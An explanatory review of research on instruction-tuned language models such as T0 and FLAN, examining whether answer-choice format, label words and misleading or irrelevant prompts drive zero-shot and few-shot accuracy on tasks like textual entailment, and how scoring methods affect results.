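# Answer-choice format as a shallow cue in instruction-tuned language models

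## Instruction tuning, answer choices and how an answer is scored

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text. Fine-tuning one on many tasks at once, which researchers call meta-training, often lets it do tasks that were not in that training. When such a model scores well on a new task, it may have followed the written instruction, or matched the task to a familiar kind of answer and produced the sort of reply that was correct during training.

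Most meta-training today is instruction tuning, in which each task comes with a written instruction. Later work followed the approach of two 2021 systems, T0 and FLAN. Google Research's *Introducing FLAN* describes the goal as a model "more amenable to solving NLP [natural language processing] tasks in general".

### Datasets rewritten as instructions

Instruction tuning is built from existing labelled data, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, pairs of questions marked as duplicates or not, and news articles marked by topic. Each record has fields and a label but no question for the model to answer, so a template supplies one. A template is a fixed piece of text with slots for the fields, together with a list of label words that stand for the labels (some papers call them verbalizers). For example, one template for news articles has the question "What label best describes this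 news article?" and the label words "World politics", "Sports", "Business" and "Science and technology".

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, gathered templates for T0 from 36 contributors through an open call. The guidelines said that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should understand each template. The researchers then used the templates to fine-tune T5, an earlier model pretrained on web text, on 39 datasets. The main version of T0 has 11 billion parameters and a smaller one has 3 billion, while FLAN has 137 billion. For FLAN, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film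 review instead of asking whether a review was positive.

Both groups tested their models on types of task that they had kept entirely out of training. For T0 these were textual entailment (whether one text implies another), coreference resolution (to whom a pronoun refers), sentence completion and word sense disambiguation (whether a word means the same in two sentences). Sanh and colleagues chose entailment partly because most people can do it without having practised it. Wei and colleagues trained a separate model for each task cluster they tested, leaving that cluster out of its training.

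The usual measure is zero-shot accuracy, the share of test items answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt. On RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), a dataset with two possible answers where guessing gives 50%, T0 reached a median of 81% over ten templates. The same model scored 52% before meta-training. FLAN averaged 78% over its own templates. The dispute over understanding is about scores like these.

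How new the held-out tasks were depends on how one defines a task. Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-tuning Language Models to Answer Prompts Better*, an early relative of T0 and FLAN, noted that no agreed definition exists. Almost any two datasets are different tasks if one compares their labels and inputs, but all datasets are the same task if one treats everything as question answering. For example, Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase detection from training whenever they tested entailment, while Sanh and colleagues kept it, arguing that a paraphrase must hold in both directions and an entailment in only one.

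T0's training data already included yes/no and true/false answers. Nine of T0's ten RTE templates use the label words "yes" and "no", and the tenth uses "true" and "false". Word sense disambiguation and one of the coreference datasets use the same two pairs. Entailment datasets with three labels add "maybe", or use sets such as "always", "sometimes" and "never". The training data contained three paraphrase datasets whose templates mostly ask a yes/no question about two pieces of text. One of those templates closely resembles the true/false template for RTE, with the same layout and the same closing words, "True or False?".

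FLAN's prompts have a similar overlap. They end in a list of the permitted answers under the heading "OPTIONS". The printed example for RTE, an entailment dataset, asks whether "we can conclude" the hypothesis from the paragraph, then lists "yes" and "no". BoolQ, a reading dataset that stayed in training when entailment was held out, has a printed example that also asks what one can conclude from a passage and lists "no" and "yes", so training still included the kind of answer used for entailment.

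### One item in three forms

This discussion uses a short RTE item from Sanh and colleagues as its running example. The premise is "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." The hypothesis is "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." The premise does not entail the hypothesis, so the right answer is the negative one. The first row below follows one of T0's templates, and the other two are variations on it.

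| Form | Text that follows the premise | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Can we infer that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq"? Yes or no? | no |
| Agree/disagree | Can we infer that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq"? Agree or disagree? | disagree |
| Lettered | Can we infer that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq"? A. Yes B. No Answer: | B |

The label space is the set of labels a task allows. RTE allows two, one for "it follows" and one for "it does not", and all three forms use both. Adding "It's impossible to say", as FLAN's prompts do for the entailment dataset ANLI, would add a third label. Going from yes/no to agree/disagree changes only the label words. Layout is the way the choices appear on the page. They can come at the end of the question, as in T0's RTE templates, in a dashed list, as in FLAN's prompts, or in a lettered list. Label space, label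 words and layout together make up the answer-choice format.

Lettering the options changes what the model has to produce as well as the layout. With FLAN's dashed list, the correct output is still the word "no", but with lettered options it is "B", which only has meaning in reference to the list.

Papers often fail to distinguish these parts. In *Guess the Instruction! Flipped Learning Makes Language Models Stronger Zero-Shot Learners* (2022), Ye, Kim and colleagues compare pairs such as yes/no and agree/disagree, which differ only in their label words. Yet when they discuss earlier work, they treat sensitivity to such wording as a sign that models overfit to the "label space" of their training. Zhong and colleagues changed several parts at once because they recast 43 datasets as yes/no questions, so that a dataset with several topics became a series of questions about one topic at a time.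 It is therefore worth checking what each experiment on "labels" changed before comparing them.

### From probabilities to an answer

A model's output is a set of probabilities, and someone has to turn these into an answer. Write *I* for the instruction, *x* for the input (here the premise and hypothesis) and *L* for the set of label words. The standard rule picks the label with the highest probability given the instruction and the input:

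$$\hat{l} = \arg\max_{l \in L} P(l \mid I, x)$$

The evaluator fills in the template and computes the probability the model assigns to each label word as the continuation of the prompt. The most probable label word counts as the model's answer. This method is called rank classification, and Sanh and colleagues used it for T0. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the probability of a label with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it.

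The rule always returns an answer, even if the model gives every label word a tiny probability and would have written something else. It also ignores synonyms. Suppose that for the Iraq item a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20, "no" 0.15, "not yet" 0.12 and "false" 0.08. (These figures, like those below, are invented.) The negative answers add up to 0.35, but the rule compares only "yes" with "no" and picks "yes". Wei and colleagues said they listed the options in FLAN's prompts because a model can spread an answer's probability over several wordings in this way.

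Evaluators can also choose what to score. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, contrast two methods. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains the question without the options, and the evaluator scores the full text of each candidate answer separately. In letter scoring, the prompt lists all the options, and the evaluator compares only the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes both as common and notes that the order of the options cannot matter in cloze scoring, because the prompt doesn't list them. T0's RTE templates combine features of both methods. They name the choices, but the evaluator scores the answer words instead of letters.

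Scoring the full text of an answer can penalise a correct answer for its wording. In an example from Robinson and colleagues, a model asked which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth* may give the genuine line a low probability simply because its English is unusual. Length matters too, because each further token multiplies the probability by another number below one. One common correction, length normalisation, takes the *n*th root of the probability of an answer with *n* tokens. Another, unconditional normalisation, divides the answer's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:" with no question, which offsets the advantage of words that are common anyway. Sanh and colleagues did not normalise for length.

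The choice can decide whether an item counts as right. Suppose that in the agree/disagree form, "agree" is one token with probability 0.30. "Disagree" is two tokens, "dis" with probability 0.35 and "agree" with probability 0.80 after "dis", so the whole word has probability 0.28. After a bare "Answer:", "agree" has probability 0.02 and "disagree" has 0.01. The last row uses the lettered form, also with invented figures.

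| What the evaluator compares | Positive answer | Negative answer | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, no correction | 0.30 | 0.28 | agree | wrong |
| Full text, length normalisation | 0.30 | √0.28 ≈ 0.53 | disagree | right |
| Full text, unconditional normalisation | 0.30 / 0.02 = 15 | 0.28 / 0.01 = 28 | disagree | right |
| Letter | A: 0.55 | B: 0.40 | A | wrong |

The first three rows come from one model, one prompt and one set of probabilities. Letter scoring needs no such correction and takes less compute. It needs one pass through the model per question, while cloze scoring needs one per option, or two per option with unconditional normalisation. It also puts the options side by side in the prompt, where the model can compare them. But the model must connect each letter with the text beside it, an ability that Robinson and colleagues call multiple choice symbol binding.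 A model may judge the headline correctly and still get the item wrong because it fails to connect "no" with "B".

A third method is to let the model write a reply and read its choice from the text. This is closest to ordinary use, and its results can differ from those of letter scoring. Suppose the most likely reply to the lettered question begins "The headline reports that none have turned up" and ends by choosing B. Its first token is "The", so the probabilities of "A" and "B" at that position belong to replies the model was unlikely to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) and *Look at the Text* (2024) both warn against relying on first-token probabilities for instruction-tuned models, for reasons like this. However, reading the text requires a person or a program to decide which answer, if any, a rambling or evasive reply gives.

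### Shallow cues and task location

A shallow cue is a feature that predicts the right output without requiring the model to understand what the task asks. Every RTE item under a given template has the same answer-choice format, so the format cannot indicate whether a particular item calls for "yes" or "no", but it can trigger a routine the model learned in training. Two pieces of text followed by "yes or no?" look much like a paraphrase question. A model that treated the Iraq item as one would correctly answer "no" because the two headlines differ in meaning, even though the task asks whether one entails the other.

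Sanh and colleagues report that one of them went through RTE and ANLI and found almost no entailed pairs that were also paraphrases. A model that took this shortcut and strictly judged paraphrase would therefore say "no" nearly every time and score close to 50% on RTE. A model that reaches 81% must be using a better method. It could understand entailment, or it could have a looser habit of saying "yes" when two texts seem to agree, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

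Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, proposed the idea of task location to explain what a prompt contributes. They were writing about OpenAI's large model GPT-3, which people often prompted with demonstrations, or worked examples placed before the test item. They argued that a few sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French, so a model that translates after reading them must already have had the ability. On this view, the demonstrations help the model find the right ability, and a short instruction such as "translate French to English" can do the same. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) calls much the same idea "task recognition" and contrasts it with true task learning.

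Task location fits well with two results from the experiments on format. A prompt's answer format can matter more than the task it came from, and demonstrations with wrong labels can do surprisingly little harm. But these results don't show which part of the prompt the model uses to locate the task. If it uses the meaning of the instruction, a misleading instruction should lower accuracy, and replacing "yes" and "no" with clear synonyms should make little difference. If it uses the answer format, roughly the reverse should happen.

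## Prompts trained on matching and mismatched answer formats

If a model identifies tasks by their answer format, training on an unrelated task should help as long as the answers take the same form. Ye, Jang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Efficiently Enhancing Zero-Shot Performance of Instruction Following Model* and concluded that a similar answer-choice format matters more than a similar task. They had built a method called RoSPr (Retrieval of Soft Prompt) to raise T0's accuracy efficiently, and they ran the format tests to help explain why it worked.

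### Soft prompts and their retrieval

A model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, or list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors placed before those of the text, and they need not correspond to any word. Training adjusts only these extra vectors, while the model's own parameters stay frozen. Ye and colleagues used 100 vectors per soft prompt, about 204,000 numbers in all, or 0.007% of the size of the 3-billion-parameter T0.

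They trained a separate soft prompt for each template. Let $x_{ik}$ and $y_{ik}$ be the input and label of item *k* in dataset *i*, and let $h_j$ be the template that turns them into text. Training looks for the vectors $E_{ij}$ that make the right answer most probable:

$$\max_{E_{ij}} P\big(h_j(y_{ik}) \mid E_{ij};\, h_j(x_{ik})\big)$$

For a film-review template, this means adjusting the 100 vectors so that T0 gives the right answer, say "positive", a higher probability. Each soft prompt was trained on one pass through at most 5,000 items. The training data came from 29 of the datasets already used to train T0. These datasets had 230 templates in total, which produced a library of 230 soft prompts.

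To choose a soft prompt for a new task, the researchers stored 100 training items with each soft prompt. A small relative of T0, with about 35 million parameters, converted every stored item into a vector. The researchers took 32 unlabeled items from the new task and looked up the ten most similar stored items for each. They put the soft prompt that appeared most often among these 320 matches in front of every test item. Since the stored items include the wording of their templates, the search can match questions by form as well as subject.

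The Iraq headline item in the previous section used the RTE template "Can we infer". For this template, the search picked a soft prompt trained to judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. With this prompt, T0's accuracy on RTE using that template rose from 59.57% to 73.29%.

The table gives averages over all templates for some of the test datasets. The last column shows the accuracy with the best soft prompt the search found for each template. Picking the best prompt requires knowing the right answers, so this column is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve.

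| Dataset | Task | T0 (3B) | With retrieved soft prompt | With best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | entailment, two labels | 64.55% | 71.54% | 73.79% |
| CB | entailment, three labels | 45.36% | 49.48% | 58.10% |
| COPA | choosing a likely cause or effect | 75.88% | 78.75% | 81.13% |
| WiC | word sense, two labels | 50.69% | 51.76% | 55.26% |
| WSC | pronoun reference, two labels | 65.10% | 64.52% | 68.17% |
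| Mean of 11 datasets | | 51.22% | 53.24% | 55.60% |

Accuracy rose on all of the eleven datasets except WSC, but RTE, CB, COPA and one part of ANLI account for more than three-quarters of the total gain. On WiC, T0's accuracy was at chance before and close to chance afterwards. Ye and colleagues point out that always answering "no" on WSC would score 63.46%, which is better than the 61.45% of the 11-billion-parameter T0. On 14 further tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult tests, mean accuracy rose from 42.56% to 44.95%. Two of these tasks gained about 18 and 22 points, while seven got worse.

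### Format against task

Ye and colleagues define answer-choice format as how the input presents the available answers. In their example of differing formats, one film-review prompt asks for "good" or "bad" and another asks for "positive" or "negative". The two prompts could have the same label space and layout, so in their usage changing only the label words counts as changing the format.

Their first test kept the source dataset fixed. For each of RTE, COPA and WiC, they took the dataset that had most often supplied the best soft prompt. Judging by the lists in their appendix, this was PAWS, a paraphrase dataset, for RTE and WiC, and CoS-E, a commonsense question dataset, for COPA. From that dataset they picked two soft prompts trained on the same data with the same settings, one using the target's answer format and the other using a different format.

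The matching soft prompt scored higher than the mismatched one on all three targets. The paper's bar charts run from 60% to 72% for RTE, 74% to 82% for COPA and 50% to 54% for WiC, so the effect on WiC was a few points at most. The soft prompts chosen by the search did about as well as the matching ones, which suggests that searching for similar inputs also tends to find similar answer formats.

The appendix gives exact figures for a similar case. For one RTE template, which uses the phrase "justified in saying" to introduce the hypothesis, the search chose a soft prompt trained on PAWS with a template for writing a paraphrase, and accuracy fell from 61.01% to 58.12%. Another PAWS soft prompt, trained with a template with a question about the two sentences, would have raised accuracy to 71.12%. Both soft prompts were trained on sentences from the same dataset, but only the second was trained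 to choose an answer.

In the second test the source task varied as well. For both RTE and WiC, which take yes/no answers, Ye and colleagues tried soft prompts trained on paraphrase detection, sentiment classification and multiple-choice question answering, once with yes/no answers and once with another format. In a yes/no sentiment template, the question might be whether the reviewer enjoyed the film, while in another template the answer would be "positive" or "negative".

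The yes/no version performed better in all six comparisons. Among the yes/no versions, sentiment classification performed best on both targets. This was surprising because deciding whether a reviewer liked a film has little to do with entailment or word senses, and the researchers cite earlier work that found it irrelevant to both. Paraphrase detection, which like RTE compares two texts, did worse. The researchers concluded that knowledge from a similar task helps only when the answer formats also match. They considered this consistent with Webson and Pavlick's work on misleading instructions and with the finding of Min and colleagues on wrongly labelled demonstrations.

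Ye and colleagues also varied the size of the library, averaging accuracy over RTE, COPA, WiC and Winogrande, another pronoun dataset. In one series, they kept the datasets the same and increased the number of templates from 60 to 120 and then 230. In the other, they added datasets, each with all its templates. For libraries of similar size, extra templates helped more, and the benefit of extra datasets levelled off. They attribute this to new templates bringing new answer formats, while datasets for the same type of task tend to repeat the old ones. However, new templates also bring new wordings of the question, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

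### How far the inference goes

The main strength of the design is that T0 is frozen. A soft prompt trained only on film reviews cannot have taught T0 entailment, so T0 already had whatever it used to answer the RTE items, and the soft prompt made T0 use it more often. This is good evidence for task location. But because T0 is frozen, the tests provide little evidence about learning. They don't show what T0 acquired during meta-training, or whether the answer format mattered then.

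It is also unclear which ability the soft prompts brought out. The Quora soft prompt cannot simply have made T0 judge whether two texts mean the same thing, because strict paraphrase judgements would score close to 50% on RTE. It could have made T0 judge whether one text entails the other or, more loosely, whether the two texts agree.

Training on yes/no reviews probably makes both "yes" and "no" more likely, but rank classification only compares their probabilities, so raising both by the same factor changes no answers. A matching soft prompt must therefore change their relative probability on some items. It could do so by helping T0 use the content of the texts, or by correcting a general bias towards one answer.

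Ye and colleagues touched on the second possibility in a variant of their method. They gave T0 the instruction without any test item and measured how evenly it spread probability over the answers *y*. With no item to judge, an unbiased model should find them equally likely. They then ranked each candidate soft prompt *E* for a template *h* by

$$\text{Score}(h, E) = \frac{\text{freq}(h, E)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[P(y \mid E, h)]}}$$

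where freq is the number of times the search found it. This favours soft prompts that leave the answers balanced. It raised the mean from 53.24% to 53.38%, so balance added little as a way of choosing among candidates. But the researchers did not report whether matching soft prompts were better balanced than mismatched ones, and without that one can't tell how much of the format effect is a corrected bias.

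Their own results also show that the source task matters. Multiple-choice question answering supplied the best candidate for 17 of the 18 templates in sentence completion, the group that includes COPA. Paraphrase detection supplied it for all ten RTE templates and eight of the ten WiC templates. For the other two WiC templates, the best candidate was a sentiment prompt whose template asked a yes/no question. The RTE result seems to conflict with the second test, where sentiment beat paraphrase on RTE, probably because the best candidate could only come from the prompts the search found, which for RTE were mostly paraphrase prompts.

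Other entries in the appendix fit the format account less well. For four of the yes/no templates for RTE, the best candidate came from the PAWS template that ends in "True or False?". It equalled or beat the soft prompt that the search had chosen, in one case by 76.53% to 71.12%. The label words evidently did not have to match exactly, although both pairs affirm or deny something. On CB, the best candidates for five of the fifteen templates came from summarising dialogues or writing a dialogue to fit a summary, tasks with no answer choices at all. One of them raised accuracy from 55.36% to 67.86%. CB has only 56 test items, so each is worth almost two percentage points, and some unexpected candidates are likely to come out best by chance. With the unfamiliar label words "guaranteed", "possible" and "impossible", T0 scored 8.93% on CB whichever candidate it received.

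Chance is also a concern in the main tests, because soft prompts are unreliable. For comparison, Ye and colleagues trained soft prompts on the target tasks themselves, using a random mix of each task's templates. On RTE this gave 63.14%, below the 64.55% that T0 scored without a soft prompt. They attribute this to training being unstable when there is little data or there are few training steps. If so, a difference between one matching and one mismatched soft prompt may partly reflect which of them happened to train well. Training several soft prompts per format from different starting points would have shown whether it does.

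The two members of a pair may also differ in more than their answers, because templates for the same dataset vary in the wording and order of the question. Ye and colleagues describe answer format as the only difference, but a clean test would take one template and change only the answer choices. All the tests used one model, with three targets in the first test and two in the second. The researchers did not try the 11-billion-parameter T0, whose much higher score on RTE leaves less doubt that it can do the task.

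They also liken soft prompts to demonstrations, which they think give hints about format and the range of inputs. But when they retrieved four training items and put them in the prompt as demonstrations, T0's accuracy on RTE dropped to 47.10%, so T0 did not get the soft prompts' benefit from ordinary worked examples. A prefix can also help without fitting the task. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following*, Ye, Hwang and colleagues later put the same fixed text in front of every input and improved instruction-tuned models by 12.26% on average, and models without instruction tuning by 34.58%. RoSPr's gain over plain T0 is therefore weak evidence about format, and the argument that format matters depends on the comparisons between matching and mismatched soft prompts.

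### Format in later work on transfer

Much of the same KAIST group soon ran an experiment that did involve training. In *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) started from T5, the model underlying T0, before any meta-training. They trained 296 "experts", each on one template of one dataset, by adding about 100 million trainable parameters. Seven experts beat the 3-billion-parameter T0 on mean score across the same eleven datasets. The best was trained only on Cosmos QA, a multiple-choice dataset about everyday situations, and averaged 54.63% against T0's 51.43%.

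That average combines high scores on some tasks with chance-level scores on others. The Cosmos QA expert scored 89.63% on COPA, compared with 75.13% for T0, and 97.06% on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story. On RTE and WiC it scored 49.53% and 49.01%, no better than guessing. Training on choosing among written-out options helped with other tasks of that kind but not with yes/no judgements about two texts. The researchers also picked this expert because it did best on the test datasets, which inflates its average.

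Their full ranking of experts shows the effect of format more clearly than RoSPr does. For some datasets, T0 has pairs of templates that differ mainly in whether the answer must be the text of the correct option or its letter or number. The table gives each expert's average accuracy over the eleven test datasets, where most templates ask for an answer in words.

| Training dataset | Pairs of templates | Trained to give the text | Trained to give the letter or number |
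|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | 4 | 54.1% | 49.3% |
| Social IQa | 1 | 53.1% | 50.4% |
| CoS-E | 3 | 49.0% | 48.6% |

The text format scored higher in all eight pairs, by margins ranging from less than half a point to almost five points. The training questions were the same within each pair, so this supports the claim that answer format affects transfer, this time for a model that was learning. Part of the difference may instead arise because writing out an answer gives a model more to learn from than producing one letter.

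Content also mattered. When Jang and colleagues trained whole models on one dataset each, the top three datasets were all multiple-choice sets about commonsense reasoning, but QuaRel, which is also multiple-choice, came last of 36. They then tested which text worked best for finding a suitable expert for a new task. Searching by the input alone gave a mean of 46.96%, by the answer choices alone 48.22%, and by both together 53.48%, compared with 43.66% for a random choice. They concluded that both kinds of information are needed. The search was also sensitive to layout, and the mean for the combined text fell to 49.52% without the headings "Answer Choices:" and "Instance:".

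In *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023) used "format" more broadly to mean the style of the whole instruction, which is a full definition with examples in some collections and a few keywords in others. They trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 on one collection and tested it on four others. The model's output exactly matched the reference answer in 4.6% of cases on average when the test prompts kept their original style, and in 36.3% after GPT-3.5 rewrote them in the style used for training.

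Style alone does not explain this jump. The rewritten prompts also included a task definition and worked examples, which the originals often lacked, and exact matching gives no credit for a right answer in the wrong form. When Liang and colleagues unified the style of mixed training data without changing the test prompts, exact matches rose only from 38.2% to 38.7%. In a smaller experiment, they added 20 tasks from T0's training collection to 20 tasks from another. When the styles differed, adding new tasks gave slightly worse results than adding repeats of the same tasks (28.3% against 29.3%). When the styles matched, the results were almost equal (30.7% against 30.8%).

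In a more recent study, *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models and measured how training on one dataset affected performance on others. They also found that similarity between datasets often failed to explain the gains. The source data's class distribution and typical output length had more influence, as did certain linguistic features. Class distribution and output length both concern the answers a model is trained to give, which is close to what Ye and colleagues had in mind. But neither is the same as answer-choice format, since two yes/no datasets can differ widely in how often "yes" is right.

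Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, looked for the same effect inside models. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five demonstrations of a simple task, such as putting a word in capitals. They then replaced the model's internal activity at the demonstrations with activity recorded during another task, and checked whether the model switched to that task. The switch worked up to 96% of the time when the tasks had compatible outputs, but the average over 56 pairs of tasks was 16.7%. The switch never worked between writing a word in capitals and writing it in capitals with a full stop, or between giving a word's length as "5" and as "five". Cheng and Zhang infer that the model represents a task as a template for its output.

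Ye and colleagues had given the label pairs "positive"/"negative" and "good"/"bad" as an example of two different formats. In the later model, swapping between sentiment prompts with these two pairs worked 95% to 100% of the time. The pairs behaved as interchangeable labels in one template, while adding a single full stop was enough to break the transfer. The tasks were tiny and came with demonstrations, so the finding may not carry over to zero-shot entailment. It does suggest that experiments that change label words and experiments that change layout may measure different things.

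## Misleading instructions and changed answer words

Soft prompts have no plain meaning, so testing whether a model understands instructions requires prompts in ordinary words. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for textual entailment, many of them deliberately misleading or irrelevant, and combined them with 13 sets of label words. They reasoned that a model that understands instructions as people do should, like a person, do well with a clear instruction and worse with a misleading one, an irrelevant one or none at all. The results below come from the paper's 2022 revision.

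### Five types of template

The main tests used RTE. In the table, P is the premise and H is the hypothesis. The last column shows each template applied to the Iraq item from the first section, whose right answer is "no".

| Type | Number of templates | Example | Answer to the Iraq item if obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 10 | P Are we justified in saying that "H"? | no |
| Moderately misleading | 5 | P Are there lots of similar words in "H"? | yes |
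| Extremely misleading | 5 | P Is this grammatically correct? H | yes |
| Irrelevant | 5 | P Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "H"? | no task given |
| Null | 2, plus 4 for one model | P H | no task given |

The moderately misleading templates contain questions about something close to entailment, such as paraphrase or shared words. The extremely misleading ones contain questions about grammar, sentiment, sport, French or whether the text starts with "the". All the template tests used "yes" and "no" as label words and put the premise before the hypothesis. Webson and Pavlick wrote the templates before running the evaluation so they could not pick ones that suited their case.

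Some misleading templates are better than others at showing whether a model follows instructions. A model that strictly judged paraphrase would score close to 50% on RTE, so a high score with the paraphrase template suggests that the model did something else. The summary template is a weaker test. One of the researchers labelled 30 training items by hand and found 17 entailments and five to eight acceptable summaries, depending on strictness. If all the summaries were among the entailed pairs, a model that obeyed the summary template would still be right on 60% to 70% of the items.

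### Templates with a few training examples

In most of the tests, Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned each model on 4 to 256 labelled RTE examples in a given template and then measured its accuracy. This few-shot training changes the model's parameters, unlike demonstrations in a prompt. They trained ALBERT, a small model that fills in blanks in a text; T5 before any instruction tuning; T0; and T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets. OpenAI's limits made fine-tuning GPT-3 impractical, so Webson and Pavlick gave it 16 demonstrations in the prompt instead.

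The table gives median accuracy on RTE.

| Model | Examples | Instructive | Irrelevant | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT (235M) | 32 | 70.2% | 72.9% | 65.2% | 70.8% | 63.2% |
| T5 (3B) | 32 | 62.3% | 63.4% | 60.1% | 61.9% | 59.4% |
| T0 (3B) | 32 | 75.5% | 76.0% | 74.9% | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| T5 (11B) | 16 | 66.8% | 64.3% | 59.6% | 59.9% | 55.6% |
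| T0 (11B) | 16 | 79.4% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 74.0% | 69.9% |
| T0++ (11B) | 16 | 83.2% | 82.7% | 81.6% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 16, in the prompt | 65.3% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 61.7% | below 50% |

Irrelevant templates worked about as well as proper instructions, and slightly better for ALBERT. Null templates were the worst for every model in the table. Neither type of misleading template was consistently better than the other. ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter T5 learned better from the extremely misleading ones, while T0 learned better from the moderately misleading ones. Webson and Pavlick write that every model did significantly better with proper instructions than with at least one misleading type, but their summary of the significance tests shows no such difference for GPT-3 or for a 770-million-parameter T5.

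The researchers acknowledge that failing to find a significant difference does not prove there is none, and base their argument on how small the differences are. This is convincing for T0 and T0++, where irrelevant and instructive templates are about half a point apart, but less so for GPT-3, where the medians differ by more than four points and each template had only one run. The reported accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept the training checkpoint that scored highest on the validation items and reported accuracy on RTE's validation set.

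These results measure how much a good instruction speeds up learning. The labelled examples reveal the task under any template, and a sentence about zoning is the same in every example, so after 16 or 32 of them the model can learn to ignore it. A proper instruction gave little advantage over such a sentence. This is surprising if models read instructions as people do, but it does not show that the models failed to understand the instruction.

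Punctuation also affected accuracy. The irrelevant templates put the hypothesis in quotation marks followed by a question mark, to match the instructive ones. When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks, the accuracy of ALBERT and T0 fell substantially with irrelevant templates but hardly changed with instructive ones. So the irrelevant templates had worked partly because they looked like questions about a quoted statement. For T5, removing the marks made no difference with irrelevant templates and improved results with instructive ones.

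### Templates without training examples

Without any examples, only the T0 models did much better than chance. GPT-3 reached its published zero-shot accuracy on RTE only with OpenAI's exact published prompt. It performed at chance with every other prompt, including clear instructions.

The next table averages the accuracies that Webson and Pavlick list for each template. It omits the null templates because their listed scores for T0++ are identical to those for the 3-billion-parameter T0, which looks like a copying error.

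| Model | Instructive | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 (3B) | 65.7% | 65.3% | 64.8% | 60.5% |
| T0 (11B) | 75.7% | 71.0% | 61.4% | 63.1% |
| T0++ (11B) | 82.4% | 73.1% | 63.5% | 57.7% |

T0++ was the only model in the study that did significantly better with instructive templates than with every other type. The gap between instructive and irrelevant templates grew from 5 points for the smaller T0 to 25 points for T0++. With three of the five irrelevant templates, T0++ scored between 48% and 51%, no better than guessing. After training on 16 examples, its median with irrelevant templates was almost 83%. The finding that irrelevant instructions work as well as proper ones therefore holds for few-shot training, but not for T0++ in the zero-shot case.

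Webson and Pavlick put more weight on individual counterexamples. When the template asked whether the text was grammatical, T0++ scored 78% on entailment. RTE's texts are all grammatical, so a model that followed the instruction would always answer "yes" and score 52.7%, the share of items where "yes" is right. T0++ also scored 78% with the proper instruction "Are we justified in saying". That was its lowest score among the ten instructive templates, so the comparison favours the misleading template, but 78% is still 25 points above the score expected from following the instruction. Similarly, T0++ scored 76% with the paraphrase template, where following the instruction would give roughly 50%.

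With other templates, T0++ may have answered the misleading question as asked. One template asks whether the texts are French, and a model that answered correctly would always say "no" and score 47.3%. T0++ scored 48.4%, though guessing would give a similar score. With the summary template it scored 69.7%, which is within the range expected of a model that answers the question as asked. T0++ therefore seems to have judged entailment under some misleading questions but not others.

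This fits the idea that a familiar kind of question triggers a routine learned in meta-training. But the outward form alone was not enough, since all five irrelevant templates also had two texts and a question mark, and T0++ still performed at chance with three of them.

Webson and Pavlick also tested T0 on WSC, the pronoun dataset, with misleading templates that asked whether a pronoun "ate cakes with" someone or was someone's mother. They found no significant difference between T0's scores with these templates and with proper instructions. This is weak evidence about whether T0 understands instructions, because it scored exactly 63.46% with five of the eight misleading templates, the same as always answering "no". "No" is also the natural answer to most of these questions. T0's best score with a proper instruction was 67.31%, so it had little ability on this task even when properly instructed.

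### Changing the label words

In the other half of the study, Webson and Pavlick held the template fixed and changed the words the model had to produce. Besides "yes" and "no", they used similar pairs such as "agree" and "disagree", arbitrary pairs such as "cat" for entailment and "dog" for no entailment, and reversed pairs, in which "no" stood for entailment and "yes" for no entailment. All the label words were single tokens, so the answer-length effects described in the first section do not arise.

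ALBERT learned far more slowly with reversed labels. With the template "Are we justified in saying" and 32 training examples, its median accuracy was 22.2 points higher with yes/no than with no/yes, while its medians for the five types of template were all within ten points of each other. Both ALBERT and T0 also did much worse with words similar in meaning to these, such as "agree" and "disagree", than with "yes" and "no", and the gap did not close until 256 examples. With many arbitrary pairs, the models struggled to reach 60% even after 64 examples.

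Label words could matter more than the instruction. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned much faster from a template that asked whether the paragraph started with "the" and used the labels "yes" and "no" than from one that correctly asked whether the hypothesis was true but used the labels "cat" and "dog". Webson and Pavlick expected the reverse from people, who would only need to work out that "cat" means yes. They cite an experiment in which adults reached 60% accuracy on a similarly arbitrary rule within 18 trials and without verbal instructions, whereas the models went over the same examples many times.

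They regard the slow learning with reversed and arbitrary labels as a good sign, because it shows that the models were sensitive to what the words mean. The models' difficulty with "agree" and "disagree" counts against them, because these words express much the same answers as "yes" and "no". However, "agree" is an odd reply to "Is it true that...?", and "good" is odder still, so some of the delay may come from the poor fit between question and answer rather than from a failure to recognise similar meanings.

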